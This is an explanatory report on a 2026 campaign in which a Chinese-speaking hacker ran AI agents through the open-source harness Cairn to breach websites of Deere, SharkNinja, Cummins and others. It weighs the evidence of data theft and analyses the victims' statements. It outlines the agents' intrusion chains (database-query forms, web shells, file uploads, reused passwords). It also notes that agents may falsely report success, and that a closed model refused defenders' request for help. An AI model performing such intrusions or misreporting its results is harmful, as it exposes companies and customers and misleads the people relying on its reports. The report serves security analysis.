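# The 2026 AI-agent breaches of Deere, SharkNinja, Cummins and others: who was hit and what data was exposed

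## The attacks, the reports about them and the terms they use

Between late September and mid-October 2026, a hacker who wrote in Chinese used AI agents to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Snorre Fagerland (2026), principal threat researcher at the security firm NorForge, described the operation in the firm's report *Inside Cairn* on 19 October. He had been reading the hacker's control panels, which were web pages that anyone on the internet could open. Because those pages also showed the victims' passwords and unrepaired weaknesses, he left out the companies' names.

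The victims' names come from a Reuters story published the same day, *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026). Reuters independently reviewed the hacker's records and identified the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins among the victims. It could not establish to what extent the breaches led to data theft.

The figure of 600,000 stolen card records that circulates alongside this news comes from a different case. Sela (2026) published it in *Autonomous AI Agents are breaking into hundreds of Online Retailers*, written for the firm Gambit Security and released on 22 September, three days before the attacks on Deere and the others began. In this report, "the Gambit campaign" means the attacks Sela describes, and "the October campaign" means the later attacks, named after the month in which the news came out.

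### Agents, harnesses and Cairn

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a web page or run a program on its own. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. The model writes a command, such as one that fetches a login page. A program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another command. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, runs out of time or someone stops it.

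The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, memory and tasks, and can run many agents at once. The model and the harness often come from different companies. Fadda (2026), in *Dentro Cairn*, points to a label in NorForge's data that combines the names of Claude Code, a coding harness from the American company Anthropic, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model. So when a news report mentions Claude Code, Anthropic's Claude model did not necessarily do the hacking. The label does not prove that DeepSeek did it either. Fadda notes that Fagerland treats such names as clues and had no bills or other records to check them against.

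Both campaigns used Cairn, an open-source harness that anyone may download and run. Its author, who goes by le1xia0, has written on X that it was not designed for hacking attacks. Fagerland describes it as a general problem-solving engine that people happen to use for penetration testing, which means breaking into systems to find their weak points, normally with the owner's permission.

A Cairn user opens a project by entering a starting point, such as a shop's web address, and a goal. The agents then work in cycles of what Cairn calls facts and intents. A fact is something an agent has discovered, such as a login form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. An intent is what the agent will try next, such as using that form to read the administrators' passwords. Every fact goes onto a board that all the project's agents share, and the user can add hints there too. One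 project that Fagerland illustrates, an attack on a major US online retailer, met its goal once the agents had put a web shell on the site. A web shell is a small script that lets an outsider run commands on the web server. A project like this can therefore count as a complete success before any customer records have been taken.

The user starts and follows all of this from a control panel, which is an ordinary web page. If the panel is on a public server without a password, anyone who finds it can see what the user sees. After reading in Gambit's report that a criminal had used Cairn, Fagerland looked for such pages with Shodan and Censys, two search engines that index internet-connected machines. He found more than 20 open panels that he judged likely to be malicious, and some that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers, which also exposed their clients' weaknesses.

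These panels belonged to the attackers' own copies of Cairn, which were left exposed, so Fagerland could watch. The agents got in through faults in the victims' websites and servers. Tom's Hardware's *A Chinese hacker used AI agents to break into more than 100* could easily mislead readers about this, because it says the agents used exposed copies of Cairn to reach Deere and SharkNinja.

### Reaching a system, seeing its data and copying it out

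In this report, a breach means unauthorised access to a website or server, whether or not the intruder takes anything. Much of the confusion about these attacks comes from treating a breach as proof of data theft.

Suppose a firm that sells kitchen mixers has one website for manuals and common questions and another for orders, which uses a database of customers' names, addresses and payment cards. An agent finds a faulty upload form on the manuals site and plants a web shell. The firm has now suffered a breach and may well appear on a list of hacked companies, though the intruder has reached only public manuals. If the agent then finds a password for the order database on the same server, logs in and displays ten rows to check that the password works, it has seen customer data. If it also sends the whole table to a computer that the hacker controls, that is data theft on the scale people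 usually imagine when they read that hackers have hit a company.

The firm may not know how separate the two sites are. Sela documented a chain of intrusions in the Gambit campaign that began at a login form whose email field let an outsider query the database. The agents used it to read one-time login codes, which the company stored as plain text, and so got past the second step of the login and into the administrators' area. An image-upload field there accepted any kind of file, which let them run programs on the server, and a lax setting then gave them full control of it. From that server they could open a shared file store on the internal network, which contained the database password for the company's blog. They used that password to take over the blog's server too. A company's claim that the breached site stood alone may be true, but somebody has to check which passwords and connections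 were on it.

There is also less difference between seeing data and copying it when the intruder is an AI agent. A human can look at a screen without copying anything, but whatever an agent reads passes into the harness as text, and usually on to the company that hosts the model. The open panels that Fagerland studied contained account secrets and API keys, which are the passwords that programs use with one another, so at least those had left some victims' systems. They are not customer records, but intruders can use them to get at such records later.

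Data theft is usually harder to prove than a breach, and the two investigations had very different access to evidence of it. Gambit recovered the attacker's staging server, a computer where an attacker keeps tools, logs and stolen data, so Sela could examine that data directly. Fagerland had the control panels, which hold the agents' reports on their own progress. A project whose goal was to gain access may contain nothing about what the hacker did afterwards.

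Attackers can also steal card details without opening a shop's database, by hiding a script called a skimmer on its website. The skimmer copies card details as customers type them and sends them elsewhere, so it works even if the shop stores no card numbers. Sela found that the operator of the Gambit campaign had installed skimmers on the websites of five companies, and lists this separately from the 600,000 card records, which came from two companies.

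### Two campaigns within three months

The starting date of the October campaign appears in the full text of the Reuters story, reprinted in Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). Set beside the dates in Gambit's report, it gives this order of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | The Gambit campaign is under way by this month, according to Sela |
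| 10–15 September | The operator of the Gambit campaign launches 105 attack projects in Cairn |
| 22 September | Gambit Security publishes its report, with the figure of 600,000 card records |
| 25 September | The October campaign begins |
| About 2 October | Fagerland starts to find open Cairn panels |
| 19 October | NorForge publishes Fagerland's report, and Reuters names Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins |

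Gambit counted the 600,000 stolen card records before the October campaign began, so the total cannot include anything that campaign's agents may have taken from Deere, SharkNinja or Cummins. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) reported the figure on 23 September, and *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) repeated it the next day. Reuters mentions the records only towards the end of its story, in a passage on the wider criminal use of AI agents. Claims Journal's copy of that story describes them as a separate case that Gambit documented in September.

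People confuse the two campaigns because they are similar. In both, agents attacked online shops with the help of Cairn, and the operator gave instructions in Chinese. The published costs also look similar, although they measure different things. Sela's figure is about $25 per target, while Fagerland's estimate for the October campaign is about $50 per successful break-in. The counts are also easy to confuse. Ofonagoro summarised the Gambit campaign as more than 100 attacks, but these were attempts, from which Gambit confirmed at least 27 compromised companies. The more than 100 companies in the headlines a month later were those whose sites the agents got into, out of a far larger number of attempts.

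Fagerland's own findings can also confuse readers. One of the other Cairn users whose panels he read stole credit card data, so any summary of his report should mention the card theft. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) correctly attributes that theft to one of several hackers. But the sentence comes between the names of Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins and an account of the hacker who attacked them, and a hurried reader will connect the theft to those companies. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) has a similar effect, because the summary below its headline describes at least three groups seeking "persistent access and financial theft". Neither article links the 600,000 cards to the October victims, but a reader who remembers Gambit's number from September could still make that link.

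Other retellings avoid this mistake. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) notes that the English-language instructions to steal cards and cryptocurrency were on a separate operation's panel and do not establish any theft in the larger campaign. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports evidence of access but says it is unknown how much data, if any, was copied.

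The use of Cairn does not link cases to each other either, because anyone can run it. By 12 November, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) had reported more victims, of a very different kind.

### What "Chinese-speaking" rests on

The October hacker is described as Chinese-speaking based on an inference from text. Fagerland sorted the panels into clusters by shared features, and he lists Chinese as the language of the busiest cluster, a group of 14 panels he labels AIA0001. The hacker's instructions to the agents ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, according to Claims Journal's copy of the Reuters story.

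That is a small sample of anybody's writing. Fagerland thinks the hacker largely automated the feeding of tasks to Cairn, so the many projects on the panels may repeat a single template. The operator of the Gambit campaign left much more evidence. Sela counted 1,951 typed prompts across 260 sessions, including short, colloquial orders in Chinese, such as one asking whether a report contained anything worth pursuing. Even those prompts show only that somebody was comfortable giving orders in Chinese. People write Chinese in Taipei, Singapore and Vancouver, and someone who doesn't know the language can have a language model translate a hundred characters.

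The published evidence doesn't give the hacker's nationality or sex, but some headlines did. Tom's Hardware's headline said "Chinese hacker", although the article's first sentence says "Chinese-speaking". *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* (Fadilpašić, 2026) uses the same term, and Harrison Dupré's headline refers to the hacker as a man. It is also uncertain whether there was only one person. Reuters describes a single hacker, while Fagerland refers sometimes to an actor and sometimes to a group.

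Fagerland saw no obvious sign of government involvement on any of the malicious panels, all of which seemed to him to serve financial ends. But his method could find only hackers who left their dashboards unsecured, and he adds that state hackers presumably know how to secure theirs. For AIA0001, there is also some evidence of a financial motive, because its targets suggested to him a plan to keep access to shops and payment systems and make money from it later.

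The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), which ten agencies from seven countries issued on 8 October, is a formal attribution to a state in an unrelated case. The agencies asserted the government link outright, named a company, Integrity Technology Group, as having enabled the hackers, and published technical traces that other organisations could use to recognise the same intruders. Neither Fagerland nor Reuters provides any of this about the hacker who broke into Deere's website.

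## What the hacker's exposed control panels show

Almost everything known about the size of the October campaign comes from 14 control panels that the hacker left open to the internet. The hacker need not have been unusually careless, because Cairn comes without a login, and users who want one have to add it themselves. The developer slabb found this by reading Cairn's source code (*The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, 2026). slabb then ran a copy with dummy workers in place of real agents and could read the whole shared board.

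### How Fagerland found the panels

Every copy of Cairn shows much the same web page, so searching Shodan or Censys for something distinctive on that page turns up other copies. Fagerland's first searches found only a handful of open panels, but new ones came online as he kept scanning. He excluded panels that were empty, asked for a password, or looked like demonstrations or the work of paid security testers, then counted those he thought likely to be malicious.

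He could see the targets' names, the instructions and the language the operator used on the open panels. Many panels were so alike in these respects that he attributed them to the same people and grouped them as AIA0001 ("AIA" stands for "AI Activity"), the cluster behind the October campaign. The operator also seemed to prefer one hosting network, Cgi Global Limited.

This is good evidence of a single operation, though separate criminals could rent servers from the same company or share instructions. Fagerland has high confidence that the cluster is malicious, but he calls the 14 panels "likely" to be associated with the group. If one or two belonged to somebody else, the campaign's totals would be slightly lower. Malicious intent is much less in doubt, because no security tester has permission to break into a thousand businesses in several countries.

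Fagerland came across the panels about a week after the attacks began, so he could not have watched the first ones. But Cairn's panels list completed projects as well as active ones. He reconstructed the operations from the saved tasks and their results, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (Antipov, 2026).

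He could not see anything the same hacker did on password-protected panels or without Cairn. The counts could therefore be too low, though there may also be doubts about some of the individual break-ins they include.

### The targets and the plan for them

One of the hacker's tasks, which Fagerland quotes in translation and calls quite typical, describes the targets as real shopping websites in the US, Canada, Japan and Australia. The sites had traffic of between 200,000 and 1.5 million, presumably in visits a month. Playwright, a browser automation program, had already checked that visitors could place orders on them.

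Before the agents started, somebody had drawn up a list of shops and tested whether the shops worked. Claims Journal's copy of the Reuters story says the hacker did almost none of the work. That seems accurate for the break-ins, but choosing the targets took some preparation, even if the hacker automated most of it.

The traffic range leaves out both the smallest shops and the largest ones. Deere may have been among the victims despite its size because the list was of websites, and a large manufacturer may run many, some with modest traffic. Fagerland describes the targets as a wide range of organisations, mostly in the US, Japan and Australia. Canada appears in the hacker's instructions but not in that summary, perhaps because it had fewer targets.

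According to Antipov, the agents' main goal on each site was to run commands on the server without logging in. They looked for common faults: forms that pass a visitor's text to the database, pages that don't check who is allowed to see them, and upload fields that accept the wrong kind of file.

In one case, the agents found no weakness in a big company's main application. They searched old records of its other systems and found a separate control panel, and after some hours of trial and error they reported that they could run commands on its server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly thirty years, told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond an amateur with borrowed tools. The case also shows how an intruder can get into a well-defended company through a system its staff may hardly think about. Nobody has published what data this company's system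 holds.

Fagerland says only that the access was for "later monetization". Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports*, says the agents' goal in each case was to prepare to skim payment cards, but cites no record from the panels to support this.

Card skimming is still a plausible plan for the October victims, but the published evidence doesn't show that it happened. A hacker who wants to skim cards needs shops where people really do place orders, and this hacker had checked for that. Skimming also requires changing the shop's pages, which someone who can run commands on the web server can often do. The hacker could also sell that access to another criminal, copy the customer database, or hold the shop to ransom. Antipov and Radar Digital both summarise the findings at some length, and neither mentions a skimmer on any site that this hacker's agents broke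 into.

### The number of break-ins and their cost

By the end of the week before Reuters published its story, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had breached those of more than 100 companies. According to Claims Journal's copy of the story, this cost roughly $5,000 in tokens, the small pieces of text that model companies charge for.

If we treat both counts as exact, about 8 percent of the attempts succeeded, and the attacks cost a little over $4 per attempt and $50 per break-in. Radar Digital gives slightly different figures from Fagerland's report: about $5 per project, including those that failed or stopped early, and a success rate of about 10 percent. The table compares the two sets of figures.

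| Basis | Attempts | Break-ins | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per break-in | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals in the Reuters story (Claims Journal) | 1,200 | 100 | 8.3% | $4.17 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Rates from Radar Digital, applied to 1,100 projects | 1,100 | 110 | 10% | $5 | $50 | $5,500 |
| The same rates, applied to 1,200 projects | 1,200 | 120 | 10% | $5 | $50 | $6,000 |

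The differences are small enough to come from rounding. A thousand projects at $5 each, with one in ten succeeding, would give the $5,000 and 100 break-ins in the Reuters story. The counts also measure slightly different things, since Fagerland counted more than 1,100 projects while Reuters counted sites, perhaps a few days later. The 8 percent figure mixes sites with companies, and one company can own several sites.

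The two ways of arriving at $50 don't confirm each other, though, because both come from Fagerland. He had no record of how many tokens the agents had used, and Radar Digital notes that NorForge acknowledged considerable uncertainty. If the true cost was $10 per project, each break-in cost about $100. If a third of the reported break-ins never happened, the cost of a real one rises from $50 to $75. The estimate also leaves out server rent and the time spent compiling the list of shops and writing the software that fed it to Cairn.

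Some of the commentary concludes more from the $50 figure than it supports. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, cited it when he told Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, that AI agents fundamentally change the economics of breaking into systems. He may well be right, since even $500 per break-in would be little compared with the wages of a skilled person working for a day or more. But Cross also calls the campaign profitable, and nobody has published any evidence that the hacker earned anything from it.

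The time per break-in is better supported than the cost. Successful projects took just under 23 hours on average, though Antipov adds that some tasks ran for more than five days. If any of those long tasks succeeded, they raised the average, and a typical break-in took less than 23 hours. The average doesn't include the time agents spent on sites they failed to enter.

A hundred break-ins of 23 hours each would take about 96 days if done one after another, but the campaign had been running for three weeks. The agents must therefore have been working on at least several sites at once, and on many more if the failed attempts took about as long. No single agent was especially fast. The hacker got through so many sites because a harness can run many agents in parallel, day and night, and because there were 14 panels.

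Cross compares the 23 hours with the time companies take to install security updates, which is usually longer. This comparison works for known faults in widely used software, where an update already exists. But many of the faults the agents looked for come from the way a particular shop built its own forms and pages, and no update will arrive for a fault the owner hasn't noticed. For those shops, noticing a day of constant probing matters more than installing updates quickly.

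### Who decides that a break-in succeeded

The operator sets a goal, and the agents report success when they think they have reached it. The hackers Fagerland watched did not all set the same goal, and Radar Digital relays his warning that the groups had different criteria for calling an operation complete. One hacker's success rate therefore cannot be compared directly with another's, and the 10 percent success rate describes only how often this hacker's agents reached the goal set for them.

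The hacker counted a site as a success only if the agents could run commands on its server, so the list of successful break-ins may leave out some companies whose data the agents saw. For example, a fault in a shop's search box might let the agents read its customer database but not run commands on the server. The shop would not count among the hundred, even though its customers' data had been exposed. We do not know whether this happened to any of the 1,100 or so sites that the agents failed to take over.

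The agents seem just as likely to err in the other direction, by reporting success when an attack failed. A language model can misread a server's response, or take a harmless one as proof that its command ran. It may also report success because its task is to succeed. Claims Journal's copy of the Reuters story and Antipov both say only that the agents *reported* running commands on the big company's forgotten control panel.

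Some of the break-ins are supported by more than the agents' own claims. According to Antipov, the NorForge researchers found a working web shell on a large parts supplier's website, which allowed an outsider to upload files. Radar Digital also says the researchers directly verified examples of compromise, but neither Antipov nor Radar Digital says how many. A few companies have also acknowledged an intrusion, and the next section covers their statements.

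A handful of the more than one hundred cases have solid confirmation. These make it hard to believe that the agents were inventing their successes wholesale, and the reports from the other sites come from the same agents working in the same way. But they don't establish whether the true total is 100 or 70. Researchers would have trouble checking the rest, because although anyone can see from outside whether a file exists at a certain web address, using a web shell would mean breaking into the site again. Outsiders cannot easily check Fagerland's count either, because he removed the victims' names and withheld the panels' addresses. Reuters has looked at the same activity independently, which helps, but it was looking at the same agents' reports.

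Antipov reports that the panels appeared to let a visitor interfere with the agents' work as well as read it, though the researchers did not try. If so, a stranger could have altered what the panels showed, which further weakens them as evidence. There is no sign that anyone did this, and no obvious reason to invent a hundred break-ins.

### Why the panels cannot settle the question of data theft

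Anything the hacker did through a web shell after a project ended would not need Cairn, so it would not appear on the panels. We would expect the same empty record whether the hacker never came back or came back in November with a skimmer.

The NorForge researchers found hundreds of passwords, keys and other secrets across all the panels. Antipov reports that an automated check confirmed 11 percent of them as valid.

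Some of the other 89 percent may also have been usable. A tool of this kind usually tries a key on the online service that issued it, and it cannot try the password of a database inside a company's own network. We don't know how many of the secrets came from the October campaign's victims, because the published figure covers several hackers. Some of the secrets belonged to the hackers.

Fagerland shows a task in which an operator had included full administrator access to a data drop, a computer on which an attacker collects data. Its contents might have answered the question, but a researcher would have had to log into somebody else's computer without permission to see them. Fagerland also does not say which hacker the data drop belonged to, so we cannot take it as a sign that the October hacker was gathering customer records.

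### A second exposure through the open panels

The panels themselves endangered the companies that the agents attacked, because Fagerland was not the only person who could read them. Another criminal would not have needed AI agents or $50 to find a way in, because the panels already showed one.

A company checking whether its data is safe may conclude that the October hacker did nothing further on its site and still not know who else read the panel. If the panels accepted changes from strangers, as they seemed to, a visitor could also have tried to use the agents for their own purposes.

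The clients of honest security testers ran the same risk. Fagerland found a considerable number of legitimate testing operations on open panels, and he declined to name the testers. Some of their clients, who had followed common security advice by having their systems tested, may have had their weaknesses listed on a public web page.

It is not clear how long the panels stayed open. NorForge has been working with Reuters to warn the affected organisations and get the panels taken offline. Some were still accessible during the investigation, according to Radar Digital, and taking them down depends on the companies that host them. Warning the victims doesn't require the hosts' help and is probably more urgent, because the web shells remain after a panel is taken down and the passwords keep working until their owners change them.

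### Replies from Cairn's author and the model companies

Cairn's author, le1xia0, acknowledged a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its list of questions. In a post on X, le1xia0 called Cairn an innovative design for multi-agent systems and said of harmful hacking with it, "that is not my intention", as quoted in Claims Journal's copy of the Reuters story.

The author's account is believable as far as it goes, and Fagerland, who has no reason to defend the software, also sees it as a general tool. slabb writes of running Cairn with "the attack mode off", which is slightly at odds with that account, but the phrase may only be slabb's shorthand for leaving out the real agents. The lack of a login did not help the hacker break into anything, and it is the only reason Fagerland could see anything. But it also exposed the victims' passwords and the testers' clients, and the reported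 part of the author's reply does not address it.

Neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek appears to have commented publicly on the October campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, before this campaign began. Anthropic says it stopped the activity in those cases, used what it learned to improve its safeguards and shared information with the authorities where appropriate.

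It is unclear whether Anthropic could have done the same here. If the hacker ran Claude Code with DeepSeek's model, the agents' work may never have passed through Anthropic's model, and Anthropic's staff would have had little to notice. DeepSeek would have been better able to see that work, provided the hacker used its paid service and not a copy of the model hosted by another company.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that attackers can use open models instead of the most capable closed ones, which only their makers can run. She said these open models have similar ability and cost less, though they may be harder to set up. No company can cut off a hacker who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the risk of cyber attacks as a reason governments may need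 to restrict open models.

Defenders also use these models. Forlini reports that when an AI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the company's staff fought it off with the help of GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, after a closed model's safety rules blocked their request for help.

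## What Deere, SharkNinja, Cummins and other victims said

Every known statement from a victim of the October campaign first appeared in one Reuters story. NorForge gave Reuters its report before publication, but the report named no victims. Reuters went through the hacker's Cairn activity to identify the companies whose websites the agents had broken into, then contacted them. Three large companies and two small ones answered.

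### How the names became public

Reading targets' names off the panels was probably easy, since a Cairn project starts from a target's web address. Fagerland published a picture of one panel, but it belonged to an unrelated hacker and its project labels did not identify anyone.

Matching a web address to a company takes more care. A shop that sells caps and toy tractors with a manufacturer's logo may belong to the manufacturer, a dealer, or a firm that licenses the name. An outsider can look up who registered the address, but the entry often shows only a privacy service, so the surest check is to ask the company. None of the three large companies is reported to have told Reuters that it had identified the wrong firm, though Cummins said someone else ran the site.

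The identification therefore shows that the hacker's records list a site connected with each of these companies as broken into. It doesn't independently confirm the break-ins, because Reuters was reading the same agents' reports as Fagerland. Reuters also wrote that it could not ascertain "the degree" to which the breaches led to data theft, so the hacker could have taken anything from nothing to whole databases. The companies' statements are the only other evidence in the story about what was taken.

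### Deere

Deere, which makes John Deere tractors and other machinery, told Reuters that it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed." Those two phrases appear to be the only published parts of its statement.

Deere did not say in its answer that anyone had broken in. The story describes the remediation as "following the incident", but those are the reporter's words. Three days later Harrison Dupré went further, writing that Deere had acted in response to "the breach". Still, companies don't usually report repairs after a failed attack, so it is reasonable to take Deere's answer as an acknowledgement of a break-in.

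Deere did not say how extensive its remediation was. Remediation can be as limited as deleting a web shell, which takes a minute and closes one way in. A thorough repair also fixes the fault that the agents used, replaces every password and key on the server, and rebuilds the server from a clean copy in case the intruder left something else behind. Replacing the passwords is especially important here because the open panels displayed victims' secrets to anyone who found them.

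The phrase "no indication" describes what Deere's staff had found by the time they answered, at most 24 days after the campaign began. How reassuring it is depends on what they could have found. A web server usually logs which page each visitor requested and when, but often not the text sent with the request. Someone reading such a log might see a few hundred requests to one odd file, the web shell, and still not know what commands the intruder ran. An intruder who can run commands may also be able to delete the log.

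As an invented example, suppose there was a 30 percent chance, before Deere looked, that the agents had opened something sensitive. If Deere's logs would show such access four times out of five, finding no sign of it lowers the chance to about 8 percent. If they would show it only one time in five, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Deere could truthfully make the same statement in both cases. A company that wants to give more assurance can say which records it checked and how far back they went.

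Deere also did not define "sensitive". The term would surely cover payment cards and passwords, but it might not cover a customer's name, email address and list of recently bought parts, which a fraudster could use to write a convincing message about a problem with the order.

Deere's word "accessed" also covers data that an intruder opened but did not copy, so its statement went further than it had to. It could have said only that it had no indication of anyone taking data.

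AGCO, another tractor maker, disclosed more about a different intrusion. Wenk (2026), in *AGCO, metro Atlanta based agriculture giant, reports cybersecurity attack*, described an incident in December with no reported link to the October campaign. AGCO said it had detected a third party's unauthorised access to systems for its precision agriculture business, which sells technology for steering machines and measuring out seed and fertiliser. It also warned that the incident could affect its revenue for the year.

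AGCO said that someone had got in, and where. Farmers who use its precision tools therefore know the breach may affect them, while Deere customers can't tell whether they have ever visited the site Deere was talking about. The comparison is a little unfair to Deere, which was answering a reporter's question and may have had a much smaller problem to describe. But if it had finished the repairs, Deere could have named the site without helping an attacker.

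### SharkNinja and its support site

SharkNinja, which makes Shark vacuum cleaners and Ninja kitchen appliances, gave the most specific answer. According to Reuters, the company said that it had contained the threat and that the hack had hit a standalone site carrying only product support information.

Reuters paraphrased this answer, so we can't be sure that "standalone" and "only" were SharkNinja's own words, and other outlets soon changed the wording. Slashdot's *A Hacker Broke Into John Deere, SharkNinja With an Army of AI* (2026), a repost of a report from The Verge, mentions a standalone site "with product support information", but omits "only", so the site might have held other things too. Harrison Dupré wrote that the site didn't contain sensitive data, which is a broader assurance than the one Reuters reported. A support site may hold customers' questions, names, addresses and the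 serial numbers of their machines, all of which some people would call product support information but customers might consider sensitive.

SharkNinja's description fits oddly with the hacker's preference for shops that were taking orders, since a site with nothing but manuals takes none.

This has at least three possible explanations. The agents may have tried a SharkNinja shop first, failed to get in, and moved on to a related site, as they did with the big company whose forgotten control panel they found. If so, the shop itself was not breached. The hacker's list may be wrong about this site, since an automated check of more than a thousand websites will make some mistakes. Or the support site may sell filters and spare parts, in which case it would have handled orders and SharkNinja's description would be too favorable.

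The last of these seems the least likely. Reuters had read the hacker's records and presumably knew which site SharkNinja meant, so a reporter could have opened it and noticed a checkout page. But SharkNinja didn't name the site, which makes this harder to judge.

If the description is right, the hacker may have gained very little. A breach does little harm when the site runs on its own server, shares no passwords with other systems, and collects nothing from visitors, and the owner rebuilds it afterwards. Companies commonly put minor sites on separate servers, partly to keep a fault in one from affecting other systems.

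A site that is separate in one way can still be connected in another. In the Gambit campaign, agents got from one server to another because a shared file store held a database password. A support site can also be connected to a shop through visitors' browsers, even if the two servers aren't connected. When a customer logs in to the shop, it gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends back with every request to show that the customer has logged in. A company can set this cookie so that the browser sends it to every site under the company's main web address. If the customer later visits the hacked support site, the browser sends the cookie there too, and the intruder may be able to use it to enter the customer's shop account.

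An intruder can also do harm by changing the content of a support site. Customers go there for phone numbers, instructions and sometimes software, and have little reason to doubt what they find. Someone who controls the server can replace the helpline number with their own, or add a page that requests a card number to confirm a warranty. This works even if the server held no customer data when it was breached. Nobody has reported any of this at SharkNinja. The company said it had contained the threat, which suggests the intruder could no longer do this by then, but doesn't show what happened earlier or how long the intruder had access.

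Separation matters much more for some of SharkNinja's other systems. James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, reported a weakness in Shark robot vacuums that the company had not fixed by mid-July, although a researcher had told it about the problem in March. Each vacuum carries a digital certificate that identifies it to the company's online service. Anyone who extracted the certificate from one vacuum could use it to run commands, with full control, on others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. This exposed live camera feeds, maps of people's homes and Wi-Fi passwords stored as plain text.

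Nobody has linked this flaw to the October campaign, and an attacker could have used it without access to the support site. But it suggests why SharkNinja customers would want to know whether that site was really separate from the systems that control their machines. If it was, the breach did not affect anybody's camera. The vacuum flaw is itself a failure of separation, because the service accepted one machine's certificate for commands to other people's machines. So a customer might fairly ask who had checked that the support site was separate, and how.

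### Cummins and its vendor's site

Cummins answered more cautiously than the other two. It told Reuters that it was "investigating the report of a potential cyber-attack" on a website run by one of its outside vendors. It neither confirmed nor denied a breach, and it is not reported to have said anything about data.

This may simply have been honest. If Cummins had only just heard of the matter from a reporter or from NorForge, it could not yet have known whether the report was true. The server's logs belonged to the vendor, so Cummins would have had to ask the vendor what happened, and then decide how far to trust an answer from the firm whose security was in question.

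It is odd that lists of companies the hacker breached include Cummins alongside SharkNinja, because the two companies gave different accounts. The case for including Cummins rests on the hacker's records, as Reuters read them. Those records are good evidence that the agents reported getting into a site connected with Cummins, but weaker evidence that anyone got into a computer belonging to Cummins. The company's answer, if accurate, suggests that the site was on someone else's computer.

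The vendor's role affects Cummins and its customers differently. For Cummins, it is mostly reassuring, because a vendor's web server usually sits outside its client's internal network, so an intruder who took over the server would have no direct route to engine designs or factory computers. But the vendor may hold a password for one of the client's systems, perhaps to check stock or pass on orders, and the intruder may find it on the server.

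The fact that Cummins didn't run a vendor's website doesn't protect customers who entered their names, addresses and card numbers there. Large companies often hire outside firms to run shops for spare parts or branded clothing, and these shops hold the kind of data that online thieves want. But an outside firm might also run a page of press photographs, which would hold no such data.

Cummins didn't say what this site was for. The company sells powertrains, generators, batteries and components online as well as through distributors and dealers, according to its profile in 3BL Media's *Cummins Inc*, so the site could have been a shop. The hacker's preference for working shops makes this somewhat more likely, but the SharkNinja case is a reason not to rely too heavily on that preference.

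Cummins also did not name the vendor. That is understandable during an investigation, but it leaves the vendor's other clients uninformed. A firm that runs websites for manufacturers may keep several of them on one server, and anyone who can run commands on that server may be able to reach them all. One successful project in Cairn could therefore expose the customers of several companies while the hacker's records mention only one. Nobody has reported that this happened here, and the vendor may well have kept its clients' websites separate.

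### The smaller businesses and the companies that did not reply

The clearest admissions in the story came from two smaller businesses, which told Reuters they had been compromised. Reuters did not name them, report what kind of sites they ran, or give any detail of what they said about customer data.

The other victims in the hacker's records did not return messages. Reuters didn't say how many it had tried to reach, so the response rate can't be calculated. The five companies that replied make up less than 5 percent of the more than 100 on the list.

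Their silence is weak evidence of anything. A small shop may have no one who handles press inquiries, and a cautious owner might delete a stranger's message about a hacked website because it resembles a common scam. Lawyers may have advised others to say nothing, and some may have looked for an intruder, found no trace of one and seen no need to reply.

The five companies' replies help indicate whether the break-ins the agents reported were real. Deere, SharkNinja and the two smaller businesses all acknowledged something, and Cummins had not reached a conclusion. If 30 percent of the reported break-ins had never happened, the chance that four companies picked at random had all been breached would be about one in four. If half had never happened, it would be one in 16. A true total of 50 therefore looks unlikely, while 70 or 80 fits the replies well.

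Even this assumes that the companies that answered were typical, and they probably weren't. A company that found no break-in might not have bothered to reply, so false reports could be more common among the companies that didn't answer.

The companies' statements about data have a similar problem, because firms with a press office and good news respond faster than firms that have just found an intruder in their order database. Deere's and SharkNinja's fairly reassuring answers don't show that the other victims were affected as little. The hacker mostly targeted shops, and a small shop is less likely than a large manufacturer to keep its manuals, orders and customer accounts on separate servers.

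### Later statements and other names

Neither SharkNinja nor Cummins appears to have said anything more in public by early December 2026, and Cummins has not announced any result of its investigation. That leaves open whether the investigation found anything, since companies often finish such work without telling the press, and any notice the law requires them to give customers or investors may come months later. Reports on Deere from the days after the story repeat what the company told Reuters.

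No reliable outlet appears to have named a fourth victim either. Neither Antipov nor Fagerland gave enough detail to identify any of the companies in the anonymous cases that NorForge described. Antipov mentions a large parts supplier on whose website the researchers found a working web shell. Deere and Cummins both sell parts, but so do thousands of other companies. The major US online retailer in Fagerland's illustration is just as hard to identify.

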